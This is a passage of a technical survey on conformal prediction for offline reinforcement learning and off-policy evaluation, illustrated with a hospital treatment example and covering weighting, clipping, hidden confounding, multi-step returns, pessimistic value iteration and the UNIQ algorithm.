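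The guarantee also needs a target policy that doesn't depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) stresses this condition, and describes earlier work on a weighted method for one-step "feedback covariate shift", in which the new distribution does depend on the data. The pessimism rule creates such a dependence because it chooses actions using bounds computed from the calibration records. The hospital can avoid the problem by splitting its records into three parts. The first trains the model, the second helps derive a policy, and the third is used to bound the outcomes of that policy once it is fixed. A record in the third part gets a positive weight only if the doctor chose the action the policy would have chosen. The resulting bound holds on average over the policy's patients, but isn't guaranteed for any single choice.

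### Counterfactual outcomes and logged decisions

A counterfactual outcome is the outcome a patient would have had under a treatment they did not receive. Lei and Candès (2020) recognised in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* that predicting it is a covariate shift problem. The recorded outcomes of surgery come from the kinds of patient whom doctors chose to operate on. Weighting each of these records by 1/π_data(surgery|s) makes them represent all patients.

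Other weights give coverage for other populations. If the hospital plans to extend surgery to the patients whom doctors did *not* operate on, the weight is (1 − π)/π, where π is the doctors' probability of operating. The weight is 1.2 for young patients and 19 for old ones, so old patients now count almost 16 times as much. If the doctors never operated on some kind of patient, the weight is infinite and so is the interval.

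In a randomised trial in which patients follow their assignment, the probabilities of treatment are known, so the method has guaranteed coverage in finite samples. For ordinary records, Lei and Candès prove that coverage is doubly robust, meaning that it is approximately right if the hospital accurately estimates either the doctors' probabilities or the conditional quantiles of the outcomes, even if it gets the other wrong. However, both estimates tend to be poor for a treatment that doctors rarely used.

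*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, by Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, extended weighted conformal prediction to logged decisions more generally. A contextual bandit is a problem with one decision per case, like the single treatment choice. The researchers describe their method as the first conformal one for this setting that handles both policies that choose at random and continuous actions, such as doses. It bounds the outcome of following a whole policy and does not require knowing which action the policy will pick.

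They weight a record by how much more likely its *outcome* is under the target policy for a patient in that state:

w(s,y) = Σₐ P(y|s,a)·π_target(a|s) / Σₐ P(y|s,a)·π_data(a|s).

Suppose 90 per cent of patients recover with surgery and 50 per cent without it, and the hospital raises the probability of surgery from 0.1 to 0.5 for everyone. The overall chance of recovery rises from 0.54 to 0.7. Patients who recovered get the weight 0.7/0.54 = 1.30, and the others get 0.3/0.46 = 0.65. These weights are much more even than the weights based on treatment, 5 and 0.56, so the effective sample size is 91 per cent of the records instead of 36 per cent. If the hospital operated on everyone, the effective sample size would be 66 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

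The method can use records of patients who never had surgery. In simulations with a fixed target action, Taufiq and colleagues found that its coverage varied less than that of Lei and Candès's approach, most clearly when calibration data was scarce. But the weights need a model of P(y|s,a), the probability of each outcome under each treatment. For a treatment with little support in the data, this model has to extrapolate, so the larger effective sample size partly reflects trust in a model that can't be checked against the data. The weights also depend on the new patient's unknown outcome, so the method has to try a grid of possible outcomes and keep those that pass.

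With exact weights, the prediction set contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α. With estimated weights ŵ, the guarantee becomes

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½·E|ŵ − w|,

where the average is over the recorded population and the weights have a mean of 1. Taufiq and colleagues adapted this result from Lei and Candès. They also show that if the outcome model's probabilities are within a factor Γ of the true ones and the behaviour policy is known, the loss of coverage is at most Γ² − 1. A factor of 1.05 already allows a loss of 10 points.

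Their main simulation had four actions and 5,000 calibration points. The behaviour policy chose one action, which depended on the state, with probability 0.1, and the target policy chose it with probability 0.7. Unweighted conformal intervals covered 85 per cent of outcomes with an average length of 9.0, and weighted ones covered 91 per cent with an average length of 10.0. Intervals taken straight from the outcome model covered 87 per cent, so calibration corrected some of that model's errors. Combining the separate intervals for all four actions covered 96 per cent with a length of 11.4.

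A change of policy can also make unweighted intervals too cautious. In an experiment with Microsoft data on the relevance of websites to users, the coverage of unweighted intervals rose from 91 to 96 per cent as the target policy moved away from the behaviour policy, while that of weighted intervals stayed between 89 and 91 per cent. Coverage also varied widely between outcomes. In one test with relevance scores from 0 to 4, the weighted sets contained the true score in 95 per cent of cases where it was 4, but in only 53 per cent where it was 1. Low scores were rare, but they matter most for pessimism. Calibrating separately for each score raised coverage to 100 per cent for a score of 1 and from 90 to 94 per cent overall.

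The method worked less well when the target policy acted very differently from the policy that produced the data. In a simulation with continuous actions, the target policy's actions were on average two standard deviations higher than the recorded ones. Coverage was 60 per cent without weights and 96 per cent with the true weights. At this distance and beyond, the estimated weights became inaccurate, and coverage with them fell below the intended level.

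### Reweighting the errors of a robot model

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested weighting on recordings of a physical robot arm. They used a released world model, which predicts what will follow an action. It takes two camera frames and the arm's movements and predicts numerical features of the next frame. The score is the size of the error in those features. They never retrained the model, so any change in coverage came from the choice of calibration or test cases.

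Mittal and Gupta used 192 one-step transitions from 15 episodes of picking, pushing and folding. They ranked the transitions by the size of the arm's movement, on a scale g from −1 to 1. Larger movements usually had larger errors, with a correlation of 0.80. They sampled the calibration data mostly from small movements, with probabilities proportional to e^(−λg), and the test data mostly from large ones, with probabilities proportional to e^(λg). At the strongest setting, λ = 1.5, the density ratio ranged from 0.05 to 20.

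For each setting they drew 500 calibration cases and 10,000 test cases from the 192 transitions, with repetition, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times. They learned the weights with a classifier, as Tibshirani and colleagues had done. It learns to tell cases in the old distribution from cases in the new one, and if it gives a case probability p of being new, the weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). This requires inputs from the new distribution but no outcomes. At a target of 90 per cent the results were:

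| Shift λ | Unweighted | True weights | Learned weights | Learned, clipped at 5 | Effective sample size, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Learned weights did as well as the true ones. The permitted error grew only from 1.18 to 1.28 as λ increased, and no bound was infinite. But coverage varied more from one calibration set to the next. The reported confidence intervals imply that its standard deviation between repetitions rose from about 1.4 to about 5 percentage points.

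#### What clipping does

Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with that limit, so that a few records can't dominate. At λ = 1.5, it raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but lowered coverage from 90.9 to 83.8 per cent.

Mittal and Gupta explain the loss with a simple argument. Any set of weights, right or wrong, is exactly right for *some* target distribution Q̂. Weighted conformal prediction has its full coverage under Q̂, so under the real target distribution Q

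coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(Q, Q̂),

where the total variation TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and Q̂ give to any event. This is the same penalty as ½·E|ŵ − w| when the weights have a mean of 1. For the learned weights it was 0.9 points, which guarantees 89.1 per cent. Clipping raised it to 18.7 points.

In the surgery example, suppose the hospital clips the weight of old patients from 5 to 2.5. It then calibrates for a population in which a third of the patients are old instead of half. The total variation distance between the two populations is 1/2 − 1/3, or about 17 points. With the normal errors above and plenty of records, the penalty drops from 19.4 to 16.4 and real coverage drops from 90 to 85 per cent. The effective sample size of 100 records rises from 36 to 62. Clipping therefore stabilises the bound by calibrating it for the wrong population. The largest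 weights belong to the cases that the data covers least, so clipping reduces caution where a pessimistic method most needs it.

The hospital doesn't know Q, so it can't compute this penalty. Mittal and Gupta derive another bound from how far the classifier's prediction loss exceeds that of the best possible classifier. At λ = 1.5, this bound guaranteed only 66.5 per cent coverage, while actual coverage was 90.9 per cent.

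#### How far the result carries

The experiment shows how badly an unweighted quantile can perform when the errors and the policy shift are related, but its conditions were unusually favourable to weighting. The researchers reweighted a fixed pool of 192 transitions instead of running a new policy on the robot. Calibration and test cases both came from this pool, so every movement in the test data could also appear in the calibration data. A new policy run on the robot might make movements that were never recorded.

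The true ratio was also easy to learn. Its log was a linear function of g, which is the form the researchers' classifier assumes, and g was the classifier's only input. A hospital with two hundred measurements doesn't know which of them determine the ratio. A flexible classifier might separate old cases from new ones almost perfectly, which would give some cases enormous weights. Tibshirani and colleagues had a mild version of this problem with only five inputs. Their random forest estimated the probability that a case was new as exactly 1 about 2 per cent of the time, so they limited its estimates to between 0.01 and 0.99.

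The guarantee applies only to a single step and to average coverage. It also assumes that the robot and its surroundings respond to each action as they did before, which would be false if, for example, the gripper had worn out. The study measured prediction errors but did not use them to choose actions, so it did not test whether reweighted bounds lead to better decisions.

### When the behaviour policy is unknown

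If a computer program chose the recorded actions and logged its probabilities, the hospital can calculate the action part of the weights exactly. If doctors chose the actions, no probabilities were recorded, so the hospital has to train a model to estimate how likely a doctor was to choose each treatment.

Small probabilities are the hardest to estimate, and errors in them affect the weights most because each weight is the inverse of a probability. If the model estimates that doctors operate on 10 per cent of old patients when the true rate is 5 per cent, the old patients' weight relative to the young ones is halved, just as it was by the clipping above, and coverage falls to 85 per cent. An error of the same size for young patients, 50 per cent instead of 45, would have little effect.

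Estimating the behaviour policy worked well when Taufiq and colleagues tested it on six classification datasets turned into decision problems. Coverage was between 90 and 95 per cent with an estimated behaviour policy, and between 88 and 92 per cent with the true one. However, the behaviour policy in these tests gave every action a reasonable probability of being chosen, which doctors may not do.

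The guarantees so far hold on average over calibration sets. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) bounds the coverage that a given dataset provides, assuming the ratio is known. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) also aims for coverage for a given dataset, and allows the behaviour policy to be unknown.

### Hidden reasons for the recorded choices

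All of these methods assume that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Lei and Candès call this assumption strong ignorability, and describe it as strong but a widely used starting point.

Suppose half of the old patients are frail, which doctors can see but the data doesn't record. The doctors operate only on those who aren't frail, whose scores after surgery average 80 with a standard deviation of 5. A 90 per cent lower bound from these records is about 73.6. If the hospital then operates on everyone and frail patients score around 40, practically all of the frail patients fall below the bound, and coverage among old patients drops to 45 per cent.

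Weighting can't correct this, because frail and robust patients look the same in the records and get the same weight. More records of the same kind don't help either, and the effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem. The error can also make a drug look worse than it is. If doctors reserve a drug for patients who seem especially ill, its recorded outcomes are worse than most patients would have on it, and a pessimistic hospital will wrongly avoid it.

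The problem disappears if chance determines the treatment, as in a randomised trial, or if the log contains everything the program used to choose its actions. With ordinary records, the hospital can assume a limit on how strong the hidden influence could be. Taufiq and colleagues cite two 2021 papers, by Jin, Ren and Candès and by Yin and colleagues, that adapt conformal prediction to this kind of sensitivity analysis for individual treatment effects.

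One way to use such a limit is to turn it into a range for each weight and take the largest penalty that any weights within those ranges produce. This can make the bound too low to be useful. For the 19 patients above, if the hospital knows only that the weight of old patients lies between 2 and 4, the bound for a new patient who is old is minus infinity.

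## Returns over many steps

A hospital that follows patients over many visits collects a lot of data from few independent cases. Suppose its calibration set holds 19 patients with 50 visits each, which gives 950 transitions. A transition is the state, treatment and reward at one visit, together with the state at the next. If the model leaves out something about a patient, such as a weak heart, it will probably overestimate that patient's outcomes at every visit. In the extreme case, each patient's 50 scores are equal, and the conformal quantile of the 950 scores is the 18th smallest of 19 different values. Its true coverage then varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, the same as with 19 independent records. With 950 independent records, the standard deviation would be 1 point.

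The exchangeable unit is usually the trajectory, which is one patient's whole sequence of states, treatments and rewards, so n is the number of trajectories. Reordering the patients leaves the joint distribution unchanged, but reordering one patient's visits could change it, for example by putting the recovery before the illness. To keep the exact guarantee, the hospital can compute one score per trajectory. If the score is the error at one randomly chosen visit, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − α for a randomly chosen visit of a new patient. If the score is the largest error over all visits, the bound holds with at least that probability for all of a new patient's visits at once.

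The outcome is also harder to observe over many steps, partly because records end before the return is complete. With γ = 0.99 and 30 recorded visits, 74 per cent of the total weight on rewards falls after the last visit. The recorded rewards also depend on the treatments the doctors chose at every visit. A new policy would have chosen other treatments, which would have led to other states, so the records contain few or no returns that show how it would have performed.

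One way to deal with this is to bound the whole return of a given policy. Another is to subtract a penalty at every step while computing the values.

### Selecting trajectories that fit the new policy

In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022) look for recorded patients whose treatments could have come from the target policy. For a single decision, the selected patients would have the wrong mix of treatments if we simply drew a treatment from the target policy for every record and kept the records where the draw matched the doctor's choice. If doctors operate on 20 per cent of patients and the target policy chooses surgery for 50 per cent, matches with surgery make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 per cent of all records and matches without surgery make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent. Only a fifth of the selected patients would then have had surgery, instead of half.

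Zhang and colleagues instead draw from a pseudo-policy, whose probabilities are proportional to the target policy's probabilities divided by the behaviour policy's. Here the ratios are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for surgery and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for no surgery, so the pseudo-policy picks surgery with probability 0.8. Then 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent of the records match with surgery and 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent match without it, which is the even mix the target policy would produce. The share of records kept, here 32 per cent, can differ between kinds of patient. The method corrects for this by weighting each kept record by one divided by its chance of being kept, then taking the weighted conformal quantile.

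When treatment spans several visits, the method repeats the draw at each visit and keeps only the trajectories that match every time. It bounds a single outcome at the end of treatment. It assumes that the recorded history contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome, and that every treatment had some minimum probability of being given in every situation. Unlike the method of Taufiq and colleagues, it needs no model of how likely each outcome is. For a single decision, coverage is at least 1 − α at any sample size if the hospital knows the behaviour policy. If the hospital has to estimate the policy from data and the estimate is good enough, coverage reaches 1 − α in the limit of large samples.

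The number of matching trajectories falls exponentially with the number of visits. Suppose doctors choose between two treatments with equal probability at each of ten visits, and the target policy prescribes a fixed sequence. On average, one trajectory in 1,024 (2¹⁰) matches that sequence. A calibration set of 10,000 trajectories would then contain about ten matches, and α = 0.1 requires at least nine. The hospital would need about 14,800 trajectories to have a 95% chance of at least nine matches. With twenty visits, about one trajectory in a million matches.

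Selection discards just as much data when the target policy is identical to the behaviour policy. The pseudo-policy then amounts to a coin toss at each visit, which matches the doctor's choice half of the time. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with a second version that keeps every trajectory and weights it by the probability that the draws would have matched. If the two policies are identical, all trajectories get the same weight and no data is lost. The weighting doesn't help when the target policy is a fixed sequence of treatments, because every trajectory that departs from the sequence has a weight of zero. A third version repeats the random selection up to 100 times and combines the resulting intervals, so the result depends less on any one set of draws.

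In simulations with 2,000 trajectories, all versions came close to the intended 90 per cent coverage in most cases. Repeating the selection made both coverage and interval length much more stable, and keeping every trajectory clearly helped with two decisions. Coverage also stayed near 90 per cent with three to five decisions, but Zhang and colleagues expect the method to be inefficient for long sequences. By the fifth decision, only about 13 of their 500 calibration trajectories would match throughout. Their test on real data, from a video platform deciding which users to show a pop-up, involved a single decision, and coverage was between 89.6 and 91.0 per cent.

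Another weakness of the weights for several visits is that they depend only on the patient's first state, while the chance of a later match can depend on how the patient has fared since. Suppose all patients start alike and the target policy always gives a certain drug. By the second visit half of the patients are well and half are ill, whatever they received before, and the doctors give the drug to 95 per cent of the well patients and 5 per cent of the ill ones. So 95 per cent of the matching trajectories come from patients who were well at the second visit, although only half would be under the target policy. The weights can't correct this because they are equal for patients with the same first state. If ill patients always end with much lower scores, a 90 per cent lower bound from the matching trajectories holds for only 47 per cent of patients under the target policy.

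The coverage result for sequences therefore seems to need the extra condition that the chance of a match at later visits doesn't depend on what has happened since the first. The simulations with three to five decisions would not have revealed this problem. They nearly met the condition, because the chance of a match was between about 0.4 and 0.5 in almost every state.

### Weighting whole trajectories

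A weight that takes every visit into account avoids this bias. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, start from the ratio

ρ = product over all visits t of π_target(aₜ|sₜ) / π_data(aₜ|sₜ),

which is how much more likely the recorded treatments are under the target policy. The hospital can't compute ρ for a new patient, whose visits haven't happened yet. Foffano and colleagues therefore weight by the average of ρ over all trajectories with the same first state and the same return. They then test each possible return for the new patient, as Taufiq and colleagues do with single outcomes.

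With the correct weights w, the interval contains the target policy's return with probability at least 1 − α at any sample size. With estimated weights ŵ, this guaranteed probability drops by ½·E|ŵ − w|, as it does for a single decision. The method assumes that the trajectories are independent, that each next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the target policy takes only actions the behaviour policy could also take.

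The product ρ becomes very uneven across trajectories over many steps. Suppose again that the doctors choose between two treatments with equal probability. The table shows the effective sample size of a large dataset under the weights ρ, as a share of its trajectories.

| Target policy's probability of the first treatment | 1 step | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
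| 0.6 | 96% | 68% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Even over 20 steps, a small change of policy leaves enough usable data, but a large one leaves too little in almost any dataset. Averaging ρ over trajectories with equal returns makes the weights more even, but the hospital then has to estimate those averages. Foffano and colleagues derive a sufficient number of trajectories for this. With the two treatments, ten steps, a fixed target sequence, ten possible first states and ten possible returns, about 400 million trajectories for each combination of first state and return suffice to get every weight within 0.1 of its true value with probability 0.9. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the result covers the worst case.

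Another way to estimate the weights is to simulate trajectories with a learned model, which works for single decisions but failed for sequences. A neural network can also be trained to predict ρ, but it tends to output zero because ρ is close to zero in almost all of its training examples and enormous in a few.

Foffano and colleagues also calibrated the two ends of the interval separately. The usual two-sided score widens an interval equally at both ends, so the interval stays centred on the typical return of the old policy. If the new policy is worse, the lower end has to drop, and the upper end needlessly rises with it. Separate calibration lets the interval shift and makes it shorter. The one-sided score used for pessimism doesn't have this problem.

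They tested the method on a simulated warehouse that holds up to ten items and orders new stock each day. The behaviour policy followed a good ordering rule 60 per cent of the time and otherwise ordered a random amount. The target policies ordered random amounts 15 to 65 per cent of the time. Over 20 days, the symmetric method kept 90 per cent coverage for every target policy, but its intervals widened as the target policy differed more from the behaviour policy. Calibrating the two ends of the interval separately gave better coverage with shorter intervals. A comparison method without conformal calibration lost coverage quickly, and over 40 days it reached 90 per cent only for target policies close to the behaviour policy.

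This test was favourable because both policies were known and there were few enough states to estimate the weights by simple averaging. Even so, for the most random target policy, ρ could reach 1.625²⁰, or about 16,500, over 20 days and about 270 million over 40 days.

### Observing a few steps and modelling the rest

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* limits the product to a few steps and deals with returns that never end. The method first learns a model of the whole distribution of returns from each state under the target policy. For each calibration transition it then builds a pseudo-return,

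G̃ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ·(a random draw from the learned distribution at the state reached after k steps).

The nonconformity score is the distance between G̃ and the model's mean return for the starting state. To correct for the change of policy, the method samples calibration segments with probability proportional to a weight that contains only k action ratios and a correction for the starting state. It repeats this many times and combines the resulting intervals.

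Drawing segments at random also breaks up the order of the visits, which makes the sample behave more like independent draws. But it can't create new patients. Segments from 19 trajectories still reflect only 19 people, and the coverage result holds only as the amount of calibration data goes to infinity. In that limit, coverage is at least

1 − α − ½·E|ŵ − w| − √(2Lγᵏ·W).

Here L is an upper bound on the density of the return. W measures the error in the learned distribution as the average distance that probability would have to move to turn it into the true distribution, in the state where this distance is largest. The result also assumes that the behaviour policy takes every action with at least some minimum probability.

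A larger k relies less on the learned model but multiplies more ratios. Suppose W is 0.5 and returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, which makes L about 0.2. With γ = 0.8, the last term allows coverage to fall by 40 percentage points at k = 1 and 26 points at k = 5. Reducing this to below 5 points requires k = 20, or k = 437 if γ = 0.99. A product of 437 ratios is unusable unless the policies are almost the same.

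Coverage in the simulations was much better than this limit suggests. With 200 or 400 trajectories of 30 steps and γ = 0.8, it was close to 90 per cent for every k from 1 to 5, both with and without a change of policy. Intervals taken directly from the learned distribution had too little coverage. The conformal intervals grew longer as k increased. Their coverage was also close to 90 per cent in Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak engine has to get a car up a hill. However, the changes of policy were small. In the simplest simulation, one transition probability rose from 0.4 to 0.5 and another fell from 0.8 to 0.7, so weighting by the actions over five steps would leave about four fifths of the effective sample size.

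The learned tail is a serious weakness for pessimism because it can contain the same error that the calibration should detect. Suppose the model overestimates the return by 20 points in every state. With γ = 0.8 and k = 1, the pseudo-return is 16 points too high, so comparing it with the model's estimate reveals only 4 points of that error. In general, the comparison reveals a fraction 1 − γᵏ of a constant error, which is about 5 per cent when γ = 0.99 and k = 5.

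All three methods bound the return of one fixed policy. A hospital could use them to compare a few candidate policies and deploy the one with the highest lower bound. If it wants the bounds for five candidates to all hold with probability 0.9, it can use α = 0.02 for each. This requires at least 49 calibration trajectories per candidate after selection, or more if their weights are uneven. To build a policy step by step, the hospital would need a separate bound for every treatment at every visit, which these methods do not provide.

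Bounding whole returns reduces excessive caution about chance. If luck is independent between visits, good and bad luck partly cancel within one patient's return, as they did earlier within groups of patients.

### A penalty at every step

The other approach computes values backwards from the last visit and subtracts a penalty each time. Jin and colleagues call it pessimistic value iteration. At each step h, starting with the last:

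1. For every state and treatment, estimate the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state, using the values already computed for step h + 1. This calculation is called a backup.
2. Subtract a penalty Γₕ(s,a).
3. If the result lies outside the range of possible returns, move it to the nearest possible value.
4. In each state, choose the treatment with the highest result and use that result as the value of the state.

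Suppose there are two visits and no discounting. At the second visit, the standard treatment has an estimate of 60 and a penalty of 5, while a rare treatment has an estimate of 70 and a penalty of 30. Subtracting the penalties leaves 55 and 40, so the value of this state is 55. At the first visit, a treatment with an expected reward of 50 leads to this state, so its estimate is 105. A penalty of 4 reduces it to 101. Without penalties the estimate would have been 120, 70 of which would have come from the rare treatment, which the records hardly support.

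Jin and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. If, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the penalty exceeds the error of the backup at every state, every treatment and every step at once, then with at least that probability

loss ≤ 2·(the sum of the expected penalties Γₕ(sₕ,aₕ) along the best policy's path).

The proof extends the argument for a single decision. Let ι be the true expected reward plus the expected computed value of the next state, minus the penalised estimate. If the penalty Γ is valid, ι lies between 0 and 2Γ. The loss equals the sum of ι along the best policy's path, minus the sum of ι along the learned policy's path, plus a term that is never positive because the learned policy always picks the action with the highest estimate. The sum along the learned policy's path can't be negative, so the loss is at most the sum along the best policy's path, which is at most twice the total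 penalty on that path. Poor data about states that the best policy never visits therefore doesn't increase this bound.

Jin and colleagues construct a valid penalty for the linear setting. If the data cover the best policy well, the limit on the loss in that setting is proportional to d^(3/2)·H²/√K, apart from logarithms, where d is the number of features, H the number of steps and K the number of trajectories. Ten times as many steps make the limit a hundred times larger, while the highest possible return grows only tenfold. Keeping the limit at the same share of that return therefore takes about a hundred times as many trajectories.

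### Why a conformal quantile is not enough

The theorem requires a penalty Γ that holds everywhere at once. If a hospital sets Γ to a conformal quantile of the backup errors, the penalty covers only one random new transition from the same source, with probability 1 − α. At α = 0.1, one transition in ten is allowed to exceed it. If failures are independent between steps, the bound holds at all of 10 steps with probability 0.35 and at all of 100 steps with probability 0.00003.

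The hospital can split the allowed failure probability α evenly between the steps. With α = 0.1 and 100 steps, each step gets 0.001, and a finite bound at that level requires at least 1/0.001 − 1 = 999 calibration points. Each trajectory supplies only one point for a given step, so the hospital needs at least 999 trajectories.

Reusing the same trajectories at every step would invalidate the rank argument. The value computed for step 100 includes a penalty calibrated on these patients, and that value enters their scores at step 99. A new patient had no influence on that penalty, so the new patient's score is no longer exchangeable with theirs. Using separate calibration patients for each step solves this, but the hospital then needs 99,900 trajectories, or about 500,000 with separate quantiles for five equally common treatments. Even then, the bounds hold simultaneously only for new transitions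 generated in the same way as the recorded ones, and a policy that acts differently also needs the one-step weights.

Using each trajectory's largest error as its score takes far less data. At α = 0.1, nine trajectories are enough for a finite bound that holds at all 100 steps of a new patient's treatment. The value estimates have to be fixed before calibration, so the hospital would lose the guarantee if it later added the penalty to the backups. The bound also applies only while the doctors keep choosing the treatments.

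### How the penalties add up

With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 per step adds up to a discounted total of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 over an unlimited number of steps. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is also 100, so subtracting the penalties would leave even the best policy with a value of zero or less.

Penalties set step by step are also larger in total than a penalty on the whole return. Suppose the errors at 100 steps are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and there is no discounting. Covering all the steps with α = 0.1 requires a penalty of about 3.09 per step, or 309 in total. The total error has a standard deviation of only 10, so a 90 per cent bound on the whole return needs a penalty of 12.8. The stepwise total is 24 times as large because it allows for a large error in the same direction at every step.

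If the model makes the same error at every step, the errors don't cancel and the two penalties are much closer. The stepwise method can also apply different penalties to different treatments, which a single penalty on the return can't do. A hospital could scale the stepwise penalties down until they give reasonable policies, but it would then need a justification for the scale other than coverage.

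### Bellman residuals as scores

To calibrate a penalty for each step, the hospital needs a score that it can compute from a single transition. The natural choice is the Bellman residual,

δ = Q̂(s,a) − [r + γ·V̂(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and V̂(s′) is the estimated value there under the target policy. A positive residual means that the estimate for this visit was higher than the observed reward and the next estimate together can account for. The hospital doesn't have to wait for the full return, and it doesn't have to multiply ratios over many visits, because the new policy's later choices enter through V̂.

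The drawback is that δ compares one estimate with another, so an error they share mostly cancels. If every value is too high by b, the residual is too high by only (1 − γ)·b. With γ = 0.99, overestimating every value by 100 points gives an average residual of 1. This is the reverse of the accumulation described earlier, in which small errors at every step add up to a large error in the value.

The error in a policy's estimated value is the expected discounted sum of the mean residuals along *that policy's own path*. Residuals in the data show this error only as far as the data covers the path. For example, suppose patients first receive treatment A, with a reward of 0, and then reach a state where doctors always gave treatment B, with a reward of 10, after which treatment ends. In that state, the model assigns a value of 50 to treatment C, which nobody has tried and whose true value is 5.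 With γ = 0.9, the estimate for A is 0.9 × 50 = 45, which is consistent with the value of 50 at the next visit. The estimate for B is 10, which is correct. Every residual in the data is therefore zero, and so is the conformal quantile. The policy still chooses C, so the patient gets 5 instead of 10, and the estimate for A is too high by 0.9 × (50 − 5) = 40.5. More records of A and B would not change this, because the only large residual belongs to C.

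Residuals can also be large even when the estimates are right. Suppose a treatment has no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 100 or a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, its true value is 45. Each observed residual is 45 − 90 = −45 or 45 − 0 = 45, so at α = 0.1 the conformal quantile is almost certainly 45 in a large dataset. Subtracting it reduces the treatment's value to 0, although the model made no error. Residuals therefore reflect both the randomness of the next state and the model's error. To separate the two, the hospital would need a second, independent next state for the same patient under the same treatment, which real records don't provide.

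Jin and colleagues use Bellman residuals for a different purpose. In the linear setting, they choose the value estimates that minimise the squared residuals, which averages out noise over many records. Their penalty is a count-based margin that doesn't depend on the size of the remaining residuals, so it stays large for a treatment like C if C's features differ from those of the recorded treatments.

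## Offline learning algorithms that use conformal calibration, and their results

UNIQ, Upadhyay's 2026 algorithm, uses held-out Bellman residuals to set its level of caution. It builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that avoids the problem with treatment C because its training never evaluates a treatment in a state where nobody recorded it.

### From IQL to UNIQ

IQL fits a state value V(s) to the Q-values of the treatments that doctors gave in state s. The loss multiplies the squared error by τ where the Q-value lies above V(s) and by 1 − τ where it lies below. The value that minimises this loss is the τ-expectile. It is the average over the doctors' choices when τ = 0.5, and a high τ brings it close to the value of the best recorded treatment. For example, if doctors gave half of the patients in a state a treatment with a Q-value of 50 and the other half one with a Q-value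 of 80, V(s) is 50 + 30τ, which is 65 for τ = 0.5, 71 for 0.7 and 77 for 0.9.

IQL then fits Q(s,a) to r + γV(s′) and trains a policy to imitate the recorded treatments. It weights each treatment by exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))), so better treatments count more.

Plain IQL uses the same τ in every state. Upadhyay lowers it where the value estimate seems uncertain:

1. Train three value networks from different random starting points, all with τ = 0.7. V̄(s) is the average of their predictions and σ(s) is the standard deviation. Six more networks, with τ = 0.5 and 0.9, serve mainly as a diagnostic.
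2. On a held-out fifth of the transitions, compute the absolute Bellman residual |r + γV̄(s′) − V̄(s)|. Take the conformal quantile q̂ of these scores at α = 0.1.
3. Compute u(s) = σ(s)/q̂.
4. Set the expectile to τ(s) = 0.5 + (τ_max − 0.5)/(1 + e^(5(u(s) − 1))), where τ_max is 0.9 or 0.95 depending on the dataset.
5. Fit Q(s,a) to r + γ[V̄(s′) − κσ(s′)], where κ is 0 or 0.5 depending on the dataset.

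With τ_max = 0.9, τ(s) is 0.87 for u = 0.5, 0.7 for u = 1 and 0.53 for u = 1.5. Training takes a million steps and recomputes q̂ every 5,000 steps.

### What the quantile controls

UNIQ has two sources of caution, τ(s) and the direct penalty κσ(s′). The quantile q̂ affects only τ(s). The size of the penalty depends instead on the raw scale of the networks' disagreement and on κ, which Upadhyay sets by hand.

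Neither source directly compares the treatments in a state, because σ depends only on the state. The direct penalty lowers a treatment's value if that treatment leads to states where the networks disagree. IQL, which imitates recorded choices, provides the protection against treatments that nobody tried.

With the normalised scores described earlier, larger errors on held-out data raise q̂ and with it the penalty. The quantile has the opposite effect in UNIQ, where a larger q̂ lowers u(s), which raises τ(s) and makes the estimate less cautious. In the state with Q-values of 50 and 80, if σ is 2 and q̂ is 1, then u(s) is 2 and V(s) is about 65. If the residuals are four times as large, u(s) falls to 0.5 and V(s) rises to 76. Upadhyay notes that residuals are large early in training, so the adaptive mechanism is almost inactive, meaning that τ(s) is close to its maximum everywhere.

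The paper's pseudocode and equations differ on which networks use τ(s). In the pseudocode, only a separate value network uses it, and that network's output, V(s), appears only in the imitation weight exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))). V(s) is the same for every treatment in a state, so changing it multiplies all their weights by the same factor. This changes how much each state counts in training, but a policy network flexible enough to fit every state would learn the same choices regardless of q̂.

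In the equations, the expectile for each of the nine networks is τ(s) multiplied by that network's own level. For the three networks at 0.7, it lies between 0.35 and 0.63 when τ_max is 0.9. Here q̂ does change the Q-values, but it also changes the residuals that determine the next q̂.

### The gap in the proof

Upadhyay's Proposition 1 states that u(s) exceeds 1 with probability at most α for states like those in the data. With α = 0.1, this would require σ(s) to exceed q̂ in at most one such state in ten. But q̂ is a quantile of residuals, so conformal prediction guarantees only that a new residual is at most q̂ with probability 0.9, which doesn't limit σ(s). Upadhyay argues in the proof that the disagreement σ(s) and the residuals are both small in well-covered states and both large elsewhere. That may often be true, but it doesn't bound the probability that σ(s) exceeds q̂.

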